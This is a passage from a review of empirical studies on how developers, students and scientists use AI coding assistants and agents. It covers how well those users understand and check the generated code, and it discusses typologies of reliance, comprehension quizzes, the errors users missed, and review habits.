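The team's larger study gave 21 participants, also students, two tasks in a similar codebase. The first was again user registration. Eleven people could use ChatGPT for it and ten could use only the web. The second task was to build the login function, which has much the same structure, and nobody could use AI or the web. Alakmeh and colleagues wanted to see how much understanding people carried over from the first task.

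The comparison showed little difference between the groups. Six of the eleven developers with ChatGPT completed registration, as did four of the ten without it. Average comprehension, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.59 with ChatGPT and 0.62 without. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that these averages hide large differences in how people rely on AI.

To find those differences, the researchers compiled a file on each participant with their background, task results, comprehension scores, screen observations, code changes, chat logs and questionnaire answers. Two of the researchers read the files for recurring patterns and reduced these to nine characteristics. One is the "Instant AI Developer", who hands the implementation to ChatGPT without first trying to understand the system. Another is the "Disoriented Developer", who keeps losing their place and edits the wrong parts. The researchers then grouped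 participants whose characteristics tended to occur together.

The developers fell into three types, depending on whether they relied on AI to understand the system, plan the change or carry it out. Self-sufficient developers can do all three themselves and use AI, if at all, to save time. Understanding-gated developers work out how the system fits together and make their own plan, but may need AI to carry it out. They check that they understand a suggestion before they adopt it. AI-steered developers cannot reliably understand the system or plan a change without AI, and they follow its instructions.

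| Type | People | First task, with ChatGPT | First task, without AI | Second task | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sufficient | 3 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.73 |
| Understanding-gated | 10 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 10 | 0.76 |
| AI-steered | 8 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0.36 |

(Some of these counts follow from the study's totals by subtraction.)

Among the developers with ChatGPT, four of the five in the AI-steered group finished the first task, but only one of the five in the understanding-gated group did. The AI-steered developers mostly let the model write a plan and then copied its code into place, which was the better strategy for anyone who cared only about finishing within the session. The understanding-gated developers spent time evaluating suggestions and debugging details, and many never reached a working solution.

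This was not over-reliance either, because the code these four people accepted worked. But seven of the eight AI-steered developers drew incomplete or wrongly connected sketches of the system, so at least three of the four who finished lacked a sound picture of it. This result is a reason not to read much into the smaller study, where both people with low comprehension failed.

The AI-steered developers seem to have known that they were missing something. After the first task, they rated their confidence about making a similar change at 1.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.7 for the self-sufficient group. Their low confidence seems to reflect known gaps more than false beliefs. The comprehension questionnaire could have distinguished the two, since it included plausible but false statements and an "I don't know" option, but the comparison between types of developer uses a single combined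 score.

A bigger weakness of the typology is that the researchers sorted people using files that already contained their comprehension scores and task results. One of the nine characteristics, "Strong Cartographer", means a score above 3.5 out of 4 on the sketch. The AI-steered group's lower understanding is therefore unsurprising, and the table isn't evidence that relying on AI caused it. Three of the eight people in that group had no AI during the study. The researchers classed them as AI-steered on signs such as frustration at working without it, and they acknowledge that poor results in that situation could mean either a habit of reliance or limited skill. Their own analysis found that prior expertise was a major factor.

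The second task does not separate the types well. None of the AI-steered developers completed it, but neither did any of the understanding-gated ones, whose comprehension was as good as the self-sufficient group's. Several of them knew what to do but got stuck on details of the programming tools that they could not look up.

Alakmeh and colleagues hypothesize that heavy reliance on AI builds up "comprehension debt", a growing gap between the code people can produce with AI and the code they understand. A session of two and a half hours is too short to test whether this debt grows. That would take something closer to a semester-long project.

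### Working code and the understanding behind it

Unlike Alakmeh and colleagues' study, which compared different people, *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025) tested the same people with and without AI, which reduces the effect of differences in skill. Fifteen graduate students added two similar features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. They spent 30 minutes on the first feature without AI, then 30 minutes on the second with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside the editor and answers questions in a chat window. After each feature, they took a test on how the codebase worked.

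With Copilot, participants spent half as long on the first part of the feature and passed an average of 7.2 of the 13 automated tests, compared with 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores did not differ significantly, at 7.3 out of 15 with Copilot and 7.9 without. Everyone used Copilot second, when they already knew the application a little, which should have raised their comprehension score with Copilot. But with only fifteen participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

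One participant passed all 13 tests by pasting in the first solution that Copilot offered, and scored 5 on comprehension. Another passed nine tests but got no points on the questions about what would happen if a piece of the existing code were removed. Of the comprehension questions, these come closest to checking a participant's mental model, because answering them requires a prediction about the system and participants can't just point to code that works.

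Qiao and colleagues then compared the eight people who understood most after using Copilot with the seven who understood least. The first group went back to look at the code about 11 times each after writing or inserting some, and the second group about twice. The second group spent 24% of their time reading Copilot's responses, against 8% for the first. The comparison does not establish whether these habits affected understanding or resulted from it. A person who can already follow the code has more reason to go back to it, while someone who can't may have little to read except Copilot's explanation.

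## What people check when they know the project and when they do not

The students in those experiments were all new to the code. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) observed 19 professional developers at Microsoft using a coding agent on open-source projects they had already contributed to.

Kumar and colleagues recruited mainly people who had made at least one change to the project in the previous three months. Someone could meet that requirement without knowing much of a codebase with more than 50 source files, so some of the 19 developers may have known only a small part of theirs. Each had about an hour to work on open issues, which are unresolved bug reports and feature requests. They used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers asked them to try to use the agent for everything and make only small changes by hand. The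 developers worked on 33 issues and sent the agent 269 prompts.

### Reading the diff before the explanation

Cursor gave the developers a live view of the agent's steps, a diff of each change and a written explanation. After responses that changed code, they reviewed the diff 67% of the time and the explanation 31% of the time. In a questionnaire afterwards, they ranked detailed explanations of changes as the least important of the agent's features. Several found the explanations too long. One developer overlooked a documentation link in a long response and searched the web for it.

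A diff shows what the agent changed more reliably than an explanation does, because the editor produces it from the files, but it is no better as evidence that the agent changed the right thing. In the missing-orders example, the diff for the time-zone fix would have been accurate, and a reader would have needed some other knowledge of the report to object to the fix.

The developers rejected changes after only 10% of the responses that contained any. They generally preferred to keep a flawed change and correct it, and 52% of their requests for code asked the agent to rework something it had already written. It is unclear how many wrong changes survived, because Kumar and colleagues counted an issue as solved when the developer was satisfied with the code. A wrong fix would have counted as solved if the developer believed it was right. By this measure, the developers solved 16 of 29 issues,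 leaving out four that they abandoned for external reasons.

The three developers who had used Cursor before read explanations after 18% of the responses that changed code, compared with 35% for the other 16 developers. These figures compare developers by their experience with the tool, not their knowledge of the project. Everyone in the study was working on a project they had contributed to, so the study can't show whether familiarity with a codebase makes people read fewer explanations.

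Developers who were more familiar with the project more often gave the agent knowledge of their own. Those with more than ten changes to the project in the previous four months did so in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for the others. The agent could not have got this knowledge, such as how the project usually handles version limits, from the issue or an error message. The developers solved 14 of the 22 issues on which they supplied such knowledge, and 2 of the 7 on which they did not. With so few issues, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. People who know a project well would also presumably solve more of its issues with any tool.

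In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, 56% said they inspected diffs, 53% focused on understanding the approach behind a change, and 63% compared the output with the requirements. But 69% of about 200 developers in the survey agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. Comparing output with requirements can be an independent check if somebody wrote the requirements before the agent described the problem.

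### P8 and the maintainer's comment

P8, a developer in Kumar and colleagues' study, became very sceptical of the agent after its explanation of the codebase seemed to contradict a project maintainer's comments on the issue. The researchers say only that the two seemed to conflict, so the episode shows how a user came to doubt the agent, but not whether the agent was wrong.

The comment was useful because the maintainer's knowledge of the project did not come from the agent. P8 had two independent descriptions of the same code and could see that they disagreed.

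Kumar and colleagues class this episode as a problem of tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and rarely write down. But the maintainer had written this knowledge in a comment under the issue, where any newcomer could have read it. A newcomer might have given the comment less weight, or not understood it well enough to notice the conflict. Still, reading an issue's discussion takes minutes, while learning the code can take days.

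Another developer knew from experience that when the project's tests took a long time to finish, they were failing. This probably wasn't written down anywhere. When the agent started the tests and they ran long, the developer carried on with the issue by hand while the agent discovered the failure.

A third developer objected to the agent's framing. The agent had described the files it considered relevant to the issue, and the developer said, "These things are true, but not necessarily things I want to modify." Checking the agent's statements against the code would have confirmed them. The developer could object only because they already had some idea of where the change belonged.

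### Scientists who know the subject but not the language

Many scientists know what an analysis is for but don't know the programming language or library used to run it. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, surveyed 199 researchers at a large American university in May 2024 and interviewed 14 of them. Ten of the 14 also supplied logs of their conversations with a model, usually ChatGPT.

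These people often had years of programming experience, but with other languages or other code. Some had joined a lab that used a different language from theirs, and others had inherited code from a colleague who had left. One faculty member with 22 years of experience had moved from FORTRAN to MATLAB and then to Python, and still found it hard to remember which kind of bracket to use. Many of the 14 used the model in place of official documentation.

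The interviewees' most common check, which 11 of them described, was to run the code and look at the output, such as the values in a table or its size. This works well for someone who knows the right result in advance. One interviewee said that data-cleaning code was easy to judge because she knew exactly what she wanted the data to look like afterwards. Some who had a model translate or reorganise an existing program compared the outputs of the old and new versions. This check is independent because the old program's output does not depend on anything the model said.

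Several interviewees read the code line by line. This can reveal a wrong step that doesn't show in the output, but it requires understanding the language and takes more work as the code gets longer. Other interviewees looked only for familiar patterns, such as a loop in roughly the right place.

Four interviewees relied on ChatGPT's own explanations to check its code. One decided to use an unfamiliar function because ChatGPT "gave a good paragraph about it". Another didn't want to look through a new version of some code, so they asked ChatGPT what it had changed. O'Brien calls this kind of checking circular. Many interviewees had turned to ChatGPT because they found outside sources, such as official documentation, too hard to use.

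### Three errors in research code

Most of the 14 were confident that they could catch a model's mistakes, but O'Brien came across three cases where they had missed something.

A psychology student asked ChatGPT to write a program that followed the signal-processing steps in a published paper. The steps were to smooth a series of measurements over a window of a certain length, then merge events that were close together. ChatGPT's program, about 40 lines long, used a window twice the correct length and never merged any events, although one block of code had the comment "merge close bursts". The student accepted the program and noticed nothing unusual until the interview.

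The student could hardly have spotted the wrong window length by looking at the output, because an over-smoothed series still looks like a smoothed series. But the student had the correct length in the paper and could have compared it with the number in the code without knowing much about the language. The merging was harder to check, because anyone skimming the program for the required steps would have found a comment describing the merge, and only a careful reading of the logic would have shown that the code below it did nothing.

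In the second case, a research assistant had inherited a script of more than 1,000 lines for running an online study. There were also two versions of an attention check, a short test of whether participants are following the instructions. The research assistant asked ChatGPT which to use, and it recommended one for its coding style and error handling. That version then appeared in the script. But the two versions differed in what happened when participants failed the check. One told them to turn up the volume and try again, while the other gave them up to two more attempts without mentioning the volume.

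The assistant assumed in their question that both versions did the same job, and ChatGPT answered on the same assumption. How to treat participants who fail a check is a study design decision that a researcher can make without reading any code. Here it looked like a question of programming style, so the assistant had no reason to use what they knew about research. Running the script would not have helped either, as long as both versions worked.

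In the third case, a postdoctoral researcher in the life sciences asked ChatGPT to add a feature to about 250 lines of code that controlled data collection from a camera. ChatGPT returned the whole script with the feature added, but it had removed the lines that switched the cameras on. The output revealed the error only the next day, when the researcher found no data from the night. A diff would have shown the missing lines immediately. Cursor displays a diff by default, whereas ChatGPT had returned only a new script, so some of the difference between these scientists and the developers Kumar and colleagues studied may come from their tools.

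An empty data file is hard to overlook, but a wrong smoothing window could easily end up in a published result. The paper's methods section would then describe an analysis that nobody had run. O'Brien points out that the error might not change the conclusion, since a sound result should survive reasonable changes to the analysis. But researchers can judge whether a change is reasonable only if they know about it. In many studies nobody knows the correct output in advance, so a wrong one does not look wrong. The interviews give no estimate of how often this happens. They covered only fourteen people, and O'Brien saw only a selection of their logs.

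*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 scientists' written accounts of a task they had done with AI, collected in a survey in the summer of 2025. Just over half (52.8%) described running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote, so the true shares are probably higher. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025), found that the best predictor of how productive scientists felt was how many lines of generated code they usually accepted at once, and long blocks are the hardest to check by reading.

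The checks that scientists reported in the 527 accounts varied little with their programming experience. This is somewhat at odds with *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), which draws on older studies to suggest that experienced developers prefer to inspect the details of the code, while novices may rely on explanations and visible results. Both could be true, since the accounts came from scientists and the older studies were mostly of software developers. It is also possible that experience affects what people notice more than which check they choose. For example, two researchers may look at a plot and only one may notice that the curve is too smooth, which in the cost-benefit model of checking means they have the same c but a different d.

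### Junior engineers on an unfamiliar application

In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied junior and senior software engineers in the summer of 2025. Five senior engineers first described tasks that require knowledge gained from experience. The researchers removed the names, and the seniors then rated the tasks and suggested improvements. This is a version of the Delphi process, a method for bringing a group of experts towards agreement. Ten junior engineers with at most about a year of full-time work experience then had 30 minutes to complete the chosen task in Cursor.

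Ten juniors had to repair an unfamiliar web application that hung without showing any error. It contained three bugs, one of which made a page update itself endlessly. Five juniors fixed all three bugs, three fixed two, one fixed one and one fixed none. J3 was the quickest, at seven minutes, but left one bug in place. Afterwards, most rated their confidence in their fix at 3 or 4 out of 5, and half of the ten rated their understanding of the codebase at 2.

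The juniors said that on code they knew, they kept the agent to small changes and often had an answer in mind before they asked. Knowledge of React, the framework behind the application, had a similar effect during the task. J1, who knew React, said it helped them decide where to look and what to ask. They also caught a small mistake when the agent added something unnecessary to a request. J6 stopped the agent when it began making one irrelevant edit after another, and said that the actual fix took three lines.

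Some juniors gave the agent much more control when the code was unfamiliar. J3 said they trusted Cursor more than themselves until a colleague's review gave them some context. J10 said Cursor "seems like it's known this codebase forever" and compared coding with agents to free fall. These juniors sound much like the AI-steered developers in Alakmeh and colleagues' study.

Others became more cautious, which did not always help. J7, who was unfamiliar with the language, mostly asked about concepts and fixed nothing. They said afterwards that they should have relied on the agent a bit more. J10 objected when the agent disabled one component of the application, although that change was not a mistake. People who don't know the system may be as suspicious of correct changes as of wrong ones.

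The seniors said they took a different approach to unfamiliar code, using AI to understand the design before letting it write anything. One liked to ask for the code path, the sequence of code that runs when a user does something, because that question leaves little room for a misleading answer. An engineer can open each file on the path and check whether it leads to the next. Some used AI only to confirm what they already expected. P3's experience with ChatGPT suggests this is riskier for a newcomer. Feng and colleagues did not watch the seniors do any of this, so these are recollections of good practice.

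### What the seniors saw in the prompts

Five other seniors then reviewed the juniors' work without knowing whose it was. Each read two juniors' code, prompts and written reports, spending about 12 minutes per junior. The researchers had already gone through the three bugs with them, which made it much easier to see where a junior had gone wrong.

One senior noticed that J10 had kept prompting without reading the replies, and called this a "prompting spiral". Another found changes in J4's code that were unrelated to the bugs, and said J4 should read diffs more carefully. Three of the five seniors urged juniors to use ordinary tools such as text search, debuggers and logs alongside the agent.

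A reviewer can also find a framing in a prompt. J6 had asked how to make a "loading" marker survive a page refresh, assuming that the application hangs because it loses this marker. The senior wanted to know where J6 got the idea, and recommended asking about typical causes instead of going straight to the agent for one specific solution.

Another senior colleague complained that juniors often told him something did not work but offered no theory of why. Users without a theory of their own have nothing to compare with the agent's theory, so they benefit from forming one even if they leave it out of the prompt.

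The seniors' impressions did not always match the results. The senior who reviewed J6 thought that J6's plain-language prompts suggested some familiarity with React, and that J8's short technical prompts had often misled J8. But J8 fixed all three bugs, while J6 fixed two. One senior also wanted to know whether the juniors had read the agent's changes before accepting them, which a list of prompts can't show.

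### Knowledge of the code, the subject and the history

These studies can only suggest which kind of knowledge best helps people notice a wrong framing, because their participants had different tasks and tools. The developers chose real issues and used an agent, the scientists mostly described past work with a chatbot, and the juniors had half an hour to find planted bugs. Feng and colleagues warn against directly comparing even their own juniors and seniors. A proper test would give the same wrong framing to people who differ in what they know.

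Knowing the language or framework seems to help people notice mostly mistakes within the agent's framing, such as the unnecessary addition that J1 caught. In the missing-orders example, a programmer who knew the language well but had never worked on the report could read the code for the wider time window, find nothing wrong and approve it.

People who know the subject can notice a problem with the framing itself if the result is implausible. A shop manager who knew that hardly anyone orders after midnight would doubt that 40 people had done so in three hours. But the agent's account gives only the total, so the manager would have to look at the times of the orders to notice. The research assistant with the two attention checks also had relevant knowledge but no prompt to use it.

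The project's history probably offers the most direct challenge to an agent's framing, because it includes the reasons the system is as it is. A colleague who remembered adding the payment filter could have named it as soon as the manager mentioned missing orders. One of the seniors in Feng and colleagues' study gave a real example, in which an AI proposed code for training a model. The code ran correctly but was incompatible with the company's software versions, a problem that only someone who knew the company's setup could see.

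Newcomers lack this history, and an agent has only the part that somebody recorded where the agent can find it. J7 said they would go to a person when the reason for a decision was "sitting in someone's head". A newcomer who can't judge the agent's explanation of the code can still ask whoever wrote the code whether the explanation sounds right, or look for a comment like the one P8 had read.

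## Students tested on websites an agent had written for them

When an agent has written the code, no colleague remembers why it was written that way. The person who requested it may be the only human who has looked at it, so other people will bring their questions to that person. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people in this position know their code. They had 54 computer science students build a small website. Half used a coding agent, and half used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. Each student then took a quiz on the code they had submitted.

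The students had a task sheet that listed what the website should do. The framing came mostly from that sheet, so the agent had little chance to mislead them about what the problem was or what counted as done. They could still fail to learn how the website worked.

### One game and two assistants

The website was a game called "zic-zac-zoe", a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column, but not a diagonal. The page also had to be centred and show a status line with the next player or the result. Students had up to 50 minutes and three starter files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's logic.

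Balepur and colleagues randomly assigned the students to the two assistants. The agent was Aider, an open-source tool running on GPT-4.1. It edited the files itself, displayed its edits as diffs that the student could accept or reject, and added a summary of at most two sentences. The chatbot used the same model but could not see the student's code. Its instructions were to explain the syntax of the three languages, keep any example to a few generic lines, and refuse to write the game or debug code a student pasted in.

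This chatbot was much less helpful than the one P3 and P11 used, so the study compares an agent with something close to writing code by hand. It can't show how agent users would compare with people using an ordinary chatbot, which will write whole functions on request. It also had no group without AI, partly because participants in such groups often use AI anyway. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, was an old model by the time the results appeared. A newer agent might have finished the game in one or two prompts instead of the average of about six, giving students even less reason to look at the code.

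Nobody told the students that a quiz would follow or that they would have to extend the website afterwards. Only 16% said they had expected the extension.

### A quiz for each student's own code

Because every student had different code, Balepur and colleagues had a language model, GPT-5.2, adapt the 12-question quiz to each website. Students answered without access to their files.

Six questions tested recall. In three, students had to tick the names of functions, page elements and style rules that existed in their code, from a list that also contained similar invented names. In the other three, they saw a snippet of their code beside a rewritten version that did the same thing, such as another way to centre the page, and had to pick the original.

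The other six questions tested whether students could work out what a snippet was for, or what would happen if one detail of it changed, while the snippet stayed on the screen. For example, the JavaScript finds the status line by its name in the HTML file. If somebody renamed the status line only in the HTML file, the JavaScript would still look for the old name, and the status would never update. Balepur and colleagues wrote templates for these questions, and the model filled in the details from the student's code. The quiz left out questions about features the student had not attempted.

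A quiz made this way could contain wrong answers, give the right ones away through its wording, or be easier for one group. To test for giveaways, two students tried 12 recall questions about code they had never seen. They got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also checked the study's own lists of functions and style rules to see whether the names marked correct were in the code and the invented ones were absent. This was true in 99% of cases for chatbot users and 100% for agent users. The pass rates for the paired snippets were 98% and 100%. The researchers checked some of the questions about page elements by hand, and 94% and 95% passed.

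They then read 20 reasoning questions from each group. Every answer was correct, but one question for a chatbot user was about the wrong function. They read another 30 questions from chatbot users and found one more about the wrong function. Errors that rare could not explain a large difference between the groups.

### Which questions the agent users got wrong

Across the four types of question, agent users averaged about 0.67 out of 1 and chatbot users about 0.84. The effect size (d), which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group, was above 0.80. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.80 means the average chatbot user did better than about 79% of agent users.

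| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tick the names that exist in your code | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Pick your own snippet from two | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| Say what this snippet is for | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Say what would happen if this changed | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.03 |

The largest gap by far was in recognising one's own code, where agent users did little better than chance. But the two snippets in each pair behave identically, so a student can pick the wrong one without believing anything false about what the website does. Students who wrote the code by hand may also remember writing it. These questions measure how closely students had looked at the code, which matters for finding their way around it later, but they are a weak test of students' mental models.

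The questions about changes are a better test, as similar ones were in Qiao and colleagues' study, and the groups scored about the same on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still understand how their website behaves, if not its code. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, since chatbot users did worse on these questions than on any other type.

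The questions about purpose are therefore the best remaining evidence that agent users understood less. Agent users could see the snippet and still chose a wrong description more than a third of the time. Differences in the code may explain some of this. Agent users' JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because the agent users' games did more. In one pair of questions that Balepur and colleagues print, the chatbot user's function only redraws the board, while the agent user's function also updates the status line, so its main purpose is a little harder to identify.

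The quiz can't distinguish students who didn't know an answer and guessed from students who were sure of a wrong answer, because each reasoning question had one right option, three wrong ones, and no "I don't know".

Students who scored higher on a short web programming test before the task also understood their code better, whichever assistant they used. They built better websites than novices when using the chatbot, but novices using the agent submitted websites just as good as theirs. A teacher or reviewer who saw only a finished website built with the agent would have learned almost nothing about how well the student understood it.

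### Extending the website without the agent

The students then had 20 minutes to add three features to their own websites: a win for occupying all four corners, red and blue symbols, and a reset button. This time everyone had the restricted chatbot. Students who had used the agent did about as well as those who had used the chatbot, though they should have struggled if they understood their code less well.

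Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out. Agent users began the extension with better websites but understood them less. To estimate the size of each effect, the researchers used a path model, a statistical method that divides the link between two things into separate routes. Here it divides the difference in extension scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) between agent and chatbot users:

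0.177 (better starting website) − 0.204 (weaker comprehension) + 0.065 (everything else) = 0.038

The total is too small to distinguish from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.163 to 0.239, so the study doesn't rule out a sizeable advantage for either group.

The scoring itself partly favours students who start with a better website. Six of the 12 rules for marking the extension fail automatically if the game has no working turns or no way of detecting a win. A chatbot user who ran out of time on the first task could therefore lose those marks even if they understood every line of their unfinished game.

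The estimate for comprehension is less secure. Balepur and colleagues assigned the assistants at random but could not do the same for comprehension, and some students may do well on both a quiz and an extension because they are careful. The model controls for their pre-test scores but not for their effort. The agent users also had only a five-minute warm-up with a chatbot that the others had already used for up to 50 minutes, which if anything makes it more surprising that they kept up.

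The result is mildly reassuring for someone who has to maintain the code, as long as the agent's code is good. An agent user who started with a faulty website would have had weaker comprehension and no good code to make up for it.

### Comprehension by review habit and prompting style

All 27 agent users could read the diffs and summaries, but they used them differently. Balepur and colleagues recorded how each student handled the agent's edits and what kinds of prompts they wrote. For each behavior, they then averaged the comprehension scores of the students who had done it at least once.

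| What the student did | Students | Comprehension | Background test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewing edits** | | | |
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Changed the edits by hand or rejected them | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Accepted all files at once | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Accepted file by file | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |
| **Writing prompts** | | | |
| Asked for an explanation of the code | 6 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
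| Copied the task criteria | 25 | 0.654 | 0.668 |
| Reported a fault to fix | 5 | 0.692 | 0.662 |
| Turned the criteria into syntax | 9 | 0.743 | 0.684 |

Among students who used the agent, those who accepted edits file by file understood their code best, but they still scored below the chatbot users' average. This is weak evidence that careful review helps, because there were only seven of these students, they chose to review that way, and they already knew more about web programming than the six who let edits through automatically. In the researchers' regression, each additional point on the background test was associated with about half a point of comprehension. At that rate, the difference in background would account for about 0.06 of the 0.16 gap in comprehension between the two groups.

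Students who changed or rejected edits scored no higher than those who clicked "Accept All", though changing or rejecting edits takes more effort. Perhaps many of them did so only when something had visibly gone wrong.

The difference between prompting styles is harder to attribute to skill, because the background scores are close. A student who copied the criteria might paste in the sentence about the status line. One who turned them into a technical prompt would tell the agent which kind of HTML element to use and where to put it, which required a small design decision first. The two groups overlap heavily, since 25 of the 27 students copied criteria at some point, including at least seven of the nine who wrote technical prompts. Copying accounted for 79% of all prompts.

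In Balepur and colleagues' figures, the six students who asked the agent for an explanation had lower comprehension than those who copied criteria, although the researchers write that the students who copied criteria had the lowest. Six students are too few to show that explanations do harm, and confused students may be the most likely to ask for one. Still, the figures provide no evidence that asking an agent to explain the whole project, as one student did, gives people a good understanding of it.

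### Why the students still preferred the agent

The agent users seem to have known that they had gaps in their understanding, like the AI-steered developers in Alakmeh and colleagues' study. After the first task, the agent users rated their understanding of their code lower than chatbot users did. Across both groups, higher ratings went with higher quiz scores and accounted for about a third of the variation in those scores.

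Despite knowing this, students in both groups preferred the agent to the chatbot for future tasks. Even those who had worked with the chatbot rated the agent at 3.9 out of 5, the chatbot at 2.7 and working without AI at 1.9. They gave their highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the agent and the chatbot.

Their comments suggest why. "I didn't have to think at all," one student wrote. Two said they felt no need to review the changes because they could preview the website. Another rarely reviewed anything despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". A preview is a reasonable way to check whether a click places the right symbol, and for a game with few rules it may be most of the checking needed. But it doesn't test code that the game has not yet run, such as the code that handles a full board with no winner.

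The students were also earning course credit for a game that nobody would play. An unnoticed error would have done them almost no harm (L in the cost-benefit model of checking was close to zero), and they had no reason to think that understanding the code would help them later. People who expect to maintain a system might review its code more.

Agents also appeal to developers, even when the alternative is a coding assistant rather than a chatbot that refuses most requests. In *From Assistants to Agents*, Appelt and Glauben (2026) compared GitHub Copilot's agent mode with its assistant inside the code editor, in an experiment with 24 developers who were getting to know an existing codebase. The agent cut the average completion time by 61.7% and the developers' rating of their workload by 57.4%, but the code was not significantly more correct. The developers also moved from working actively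 with the tool to supervising it passively. The experiment measured productivity, workload and behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the developers understood the codebase any less.

### Professional developers learning an unfamiliar library

The students had at least some knowledge of the languages they were using. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) instead studied people learning something new. Their randomised experiment, part of a fellows programme at Anthropic, had 52 participants, mostly professional or freelance programmers. All used Python at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

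Participants had 35 minutes to write two short pieces of code, a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of the participants had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and would write a complete solution if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding faults in Trio code, reading it and explaining the ideas behind it. Unlike the students, they knew about the quiz in advance.

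In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the group that was supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin then recruited through another platform and checked screen recordings. Balepur and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every participant a chatbot.

Participants with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. In the paper, the difference is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.738. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance.

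The largest gap was on the debugging questions. Participants without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with the assistant. Some of these errors came from misusing Trio, and solving them required the same ideas that the quiz tested. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference. An assistant that prevents errors also gives people fewer chances to find out from the software that they have misunderstood it.

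They then watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants with the assistant by how they had used it.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
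| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Kept asking it to debug or verify their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and took slightly less time. They ran into many errors, which they fixed themselves. Those who repeatedly asked the assistant to debug their code, as P11 did with ChatGPT, were the slowest and scored the lowest.

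The best average, 86%, comes from only two people. Participants also chose these ways of working themselves, so their scores may partly reflect what they already understood. A developer who already grasps the ideas can ask good questions about them, while one who is lost may see no option but to paste in the error. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same objection and compares this experiment with others in which people chose how to use AI. The average effects in those experiments differ in direction. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42.

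The experiments agree more closely on who lost out. In the first, people who had the assistant generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it, and those who asked it to explain concepts gained most. In the second, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. This repeated pattern makes it more plausible that how people use an assistant affects what they learn, but self-selection could have produced the pattern in both experiments.

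Explanations appear to have helped the developers more than they helped Balepur's six students. The developers mostly asked about the library or about code they were working on. A request to explain a whole project is much broader, and its answer is easier to read without checking it against anything. Both studies were small, so the difference may also be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who pasted in the assistant's code and people who retyped it. If that holds more generally, the chatbot users' better understanding in the website study probably came from working out what to write, not from the typing. The finding also suggests that an interface that made people retype an agent's code would do little to improve their understanding.

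### Testing for false beliefs

The scores in both experiments mostly show what people had failed to learn. Neither team planted a false statement in an assistant's account and checked who believed it, so the scores don't measure rates of over-reliance.

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, came closer to separating false beliefs from gaps in knowledge. They recruited 32 students from introductory programming courses. Each student read a description of a function with one example and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. The student then read code for that function, written by the model Code Llama, and predicted what the code would actually return for the same inputs. Half of the code versions were faulty. In one problem, the function had to reverse every word in a list and then sort the list, but a faulty version reversed the words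 again at the end.

A student who assumes the code matches its description will give the same answers both times. If the code is faulty, that student will make a particular wrong prediction, whereas someone who can't follow the code will make scattered errors. The students succeeded on only 32.5% of the 160 tasks. The reasons Zi and colleagues give include automation bias, unfamiliar Python syntax and difficulties for non-native English speakers.

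The participants were beginners reading short functions from a model that was already dated, and none of them had asked for the code. But the same method would work with an agent's summary in place of the description. A researcher could give people a summary with one error, let them read the diff, and ask what the program will do with an input where the summary and the diff disagree. Researchers could also identify people's false beliefs about a program by comparing their own descriptions of it with its code.

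## A semester in which student teams lost track of their own code

The laboratory studies so far lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show what happens when people keep building on code they don't understand. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 senior software engineering students over a semester-long team project at the University of Victoria in Canada.

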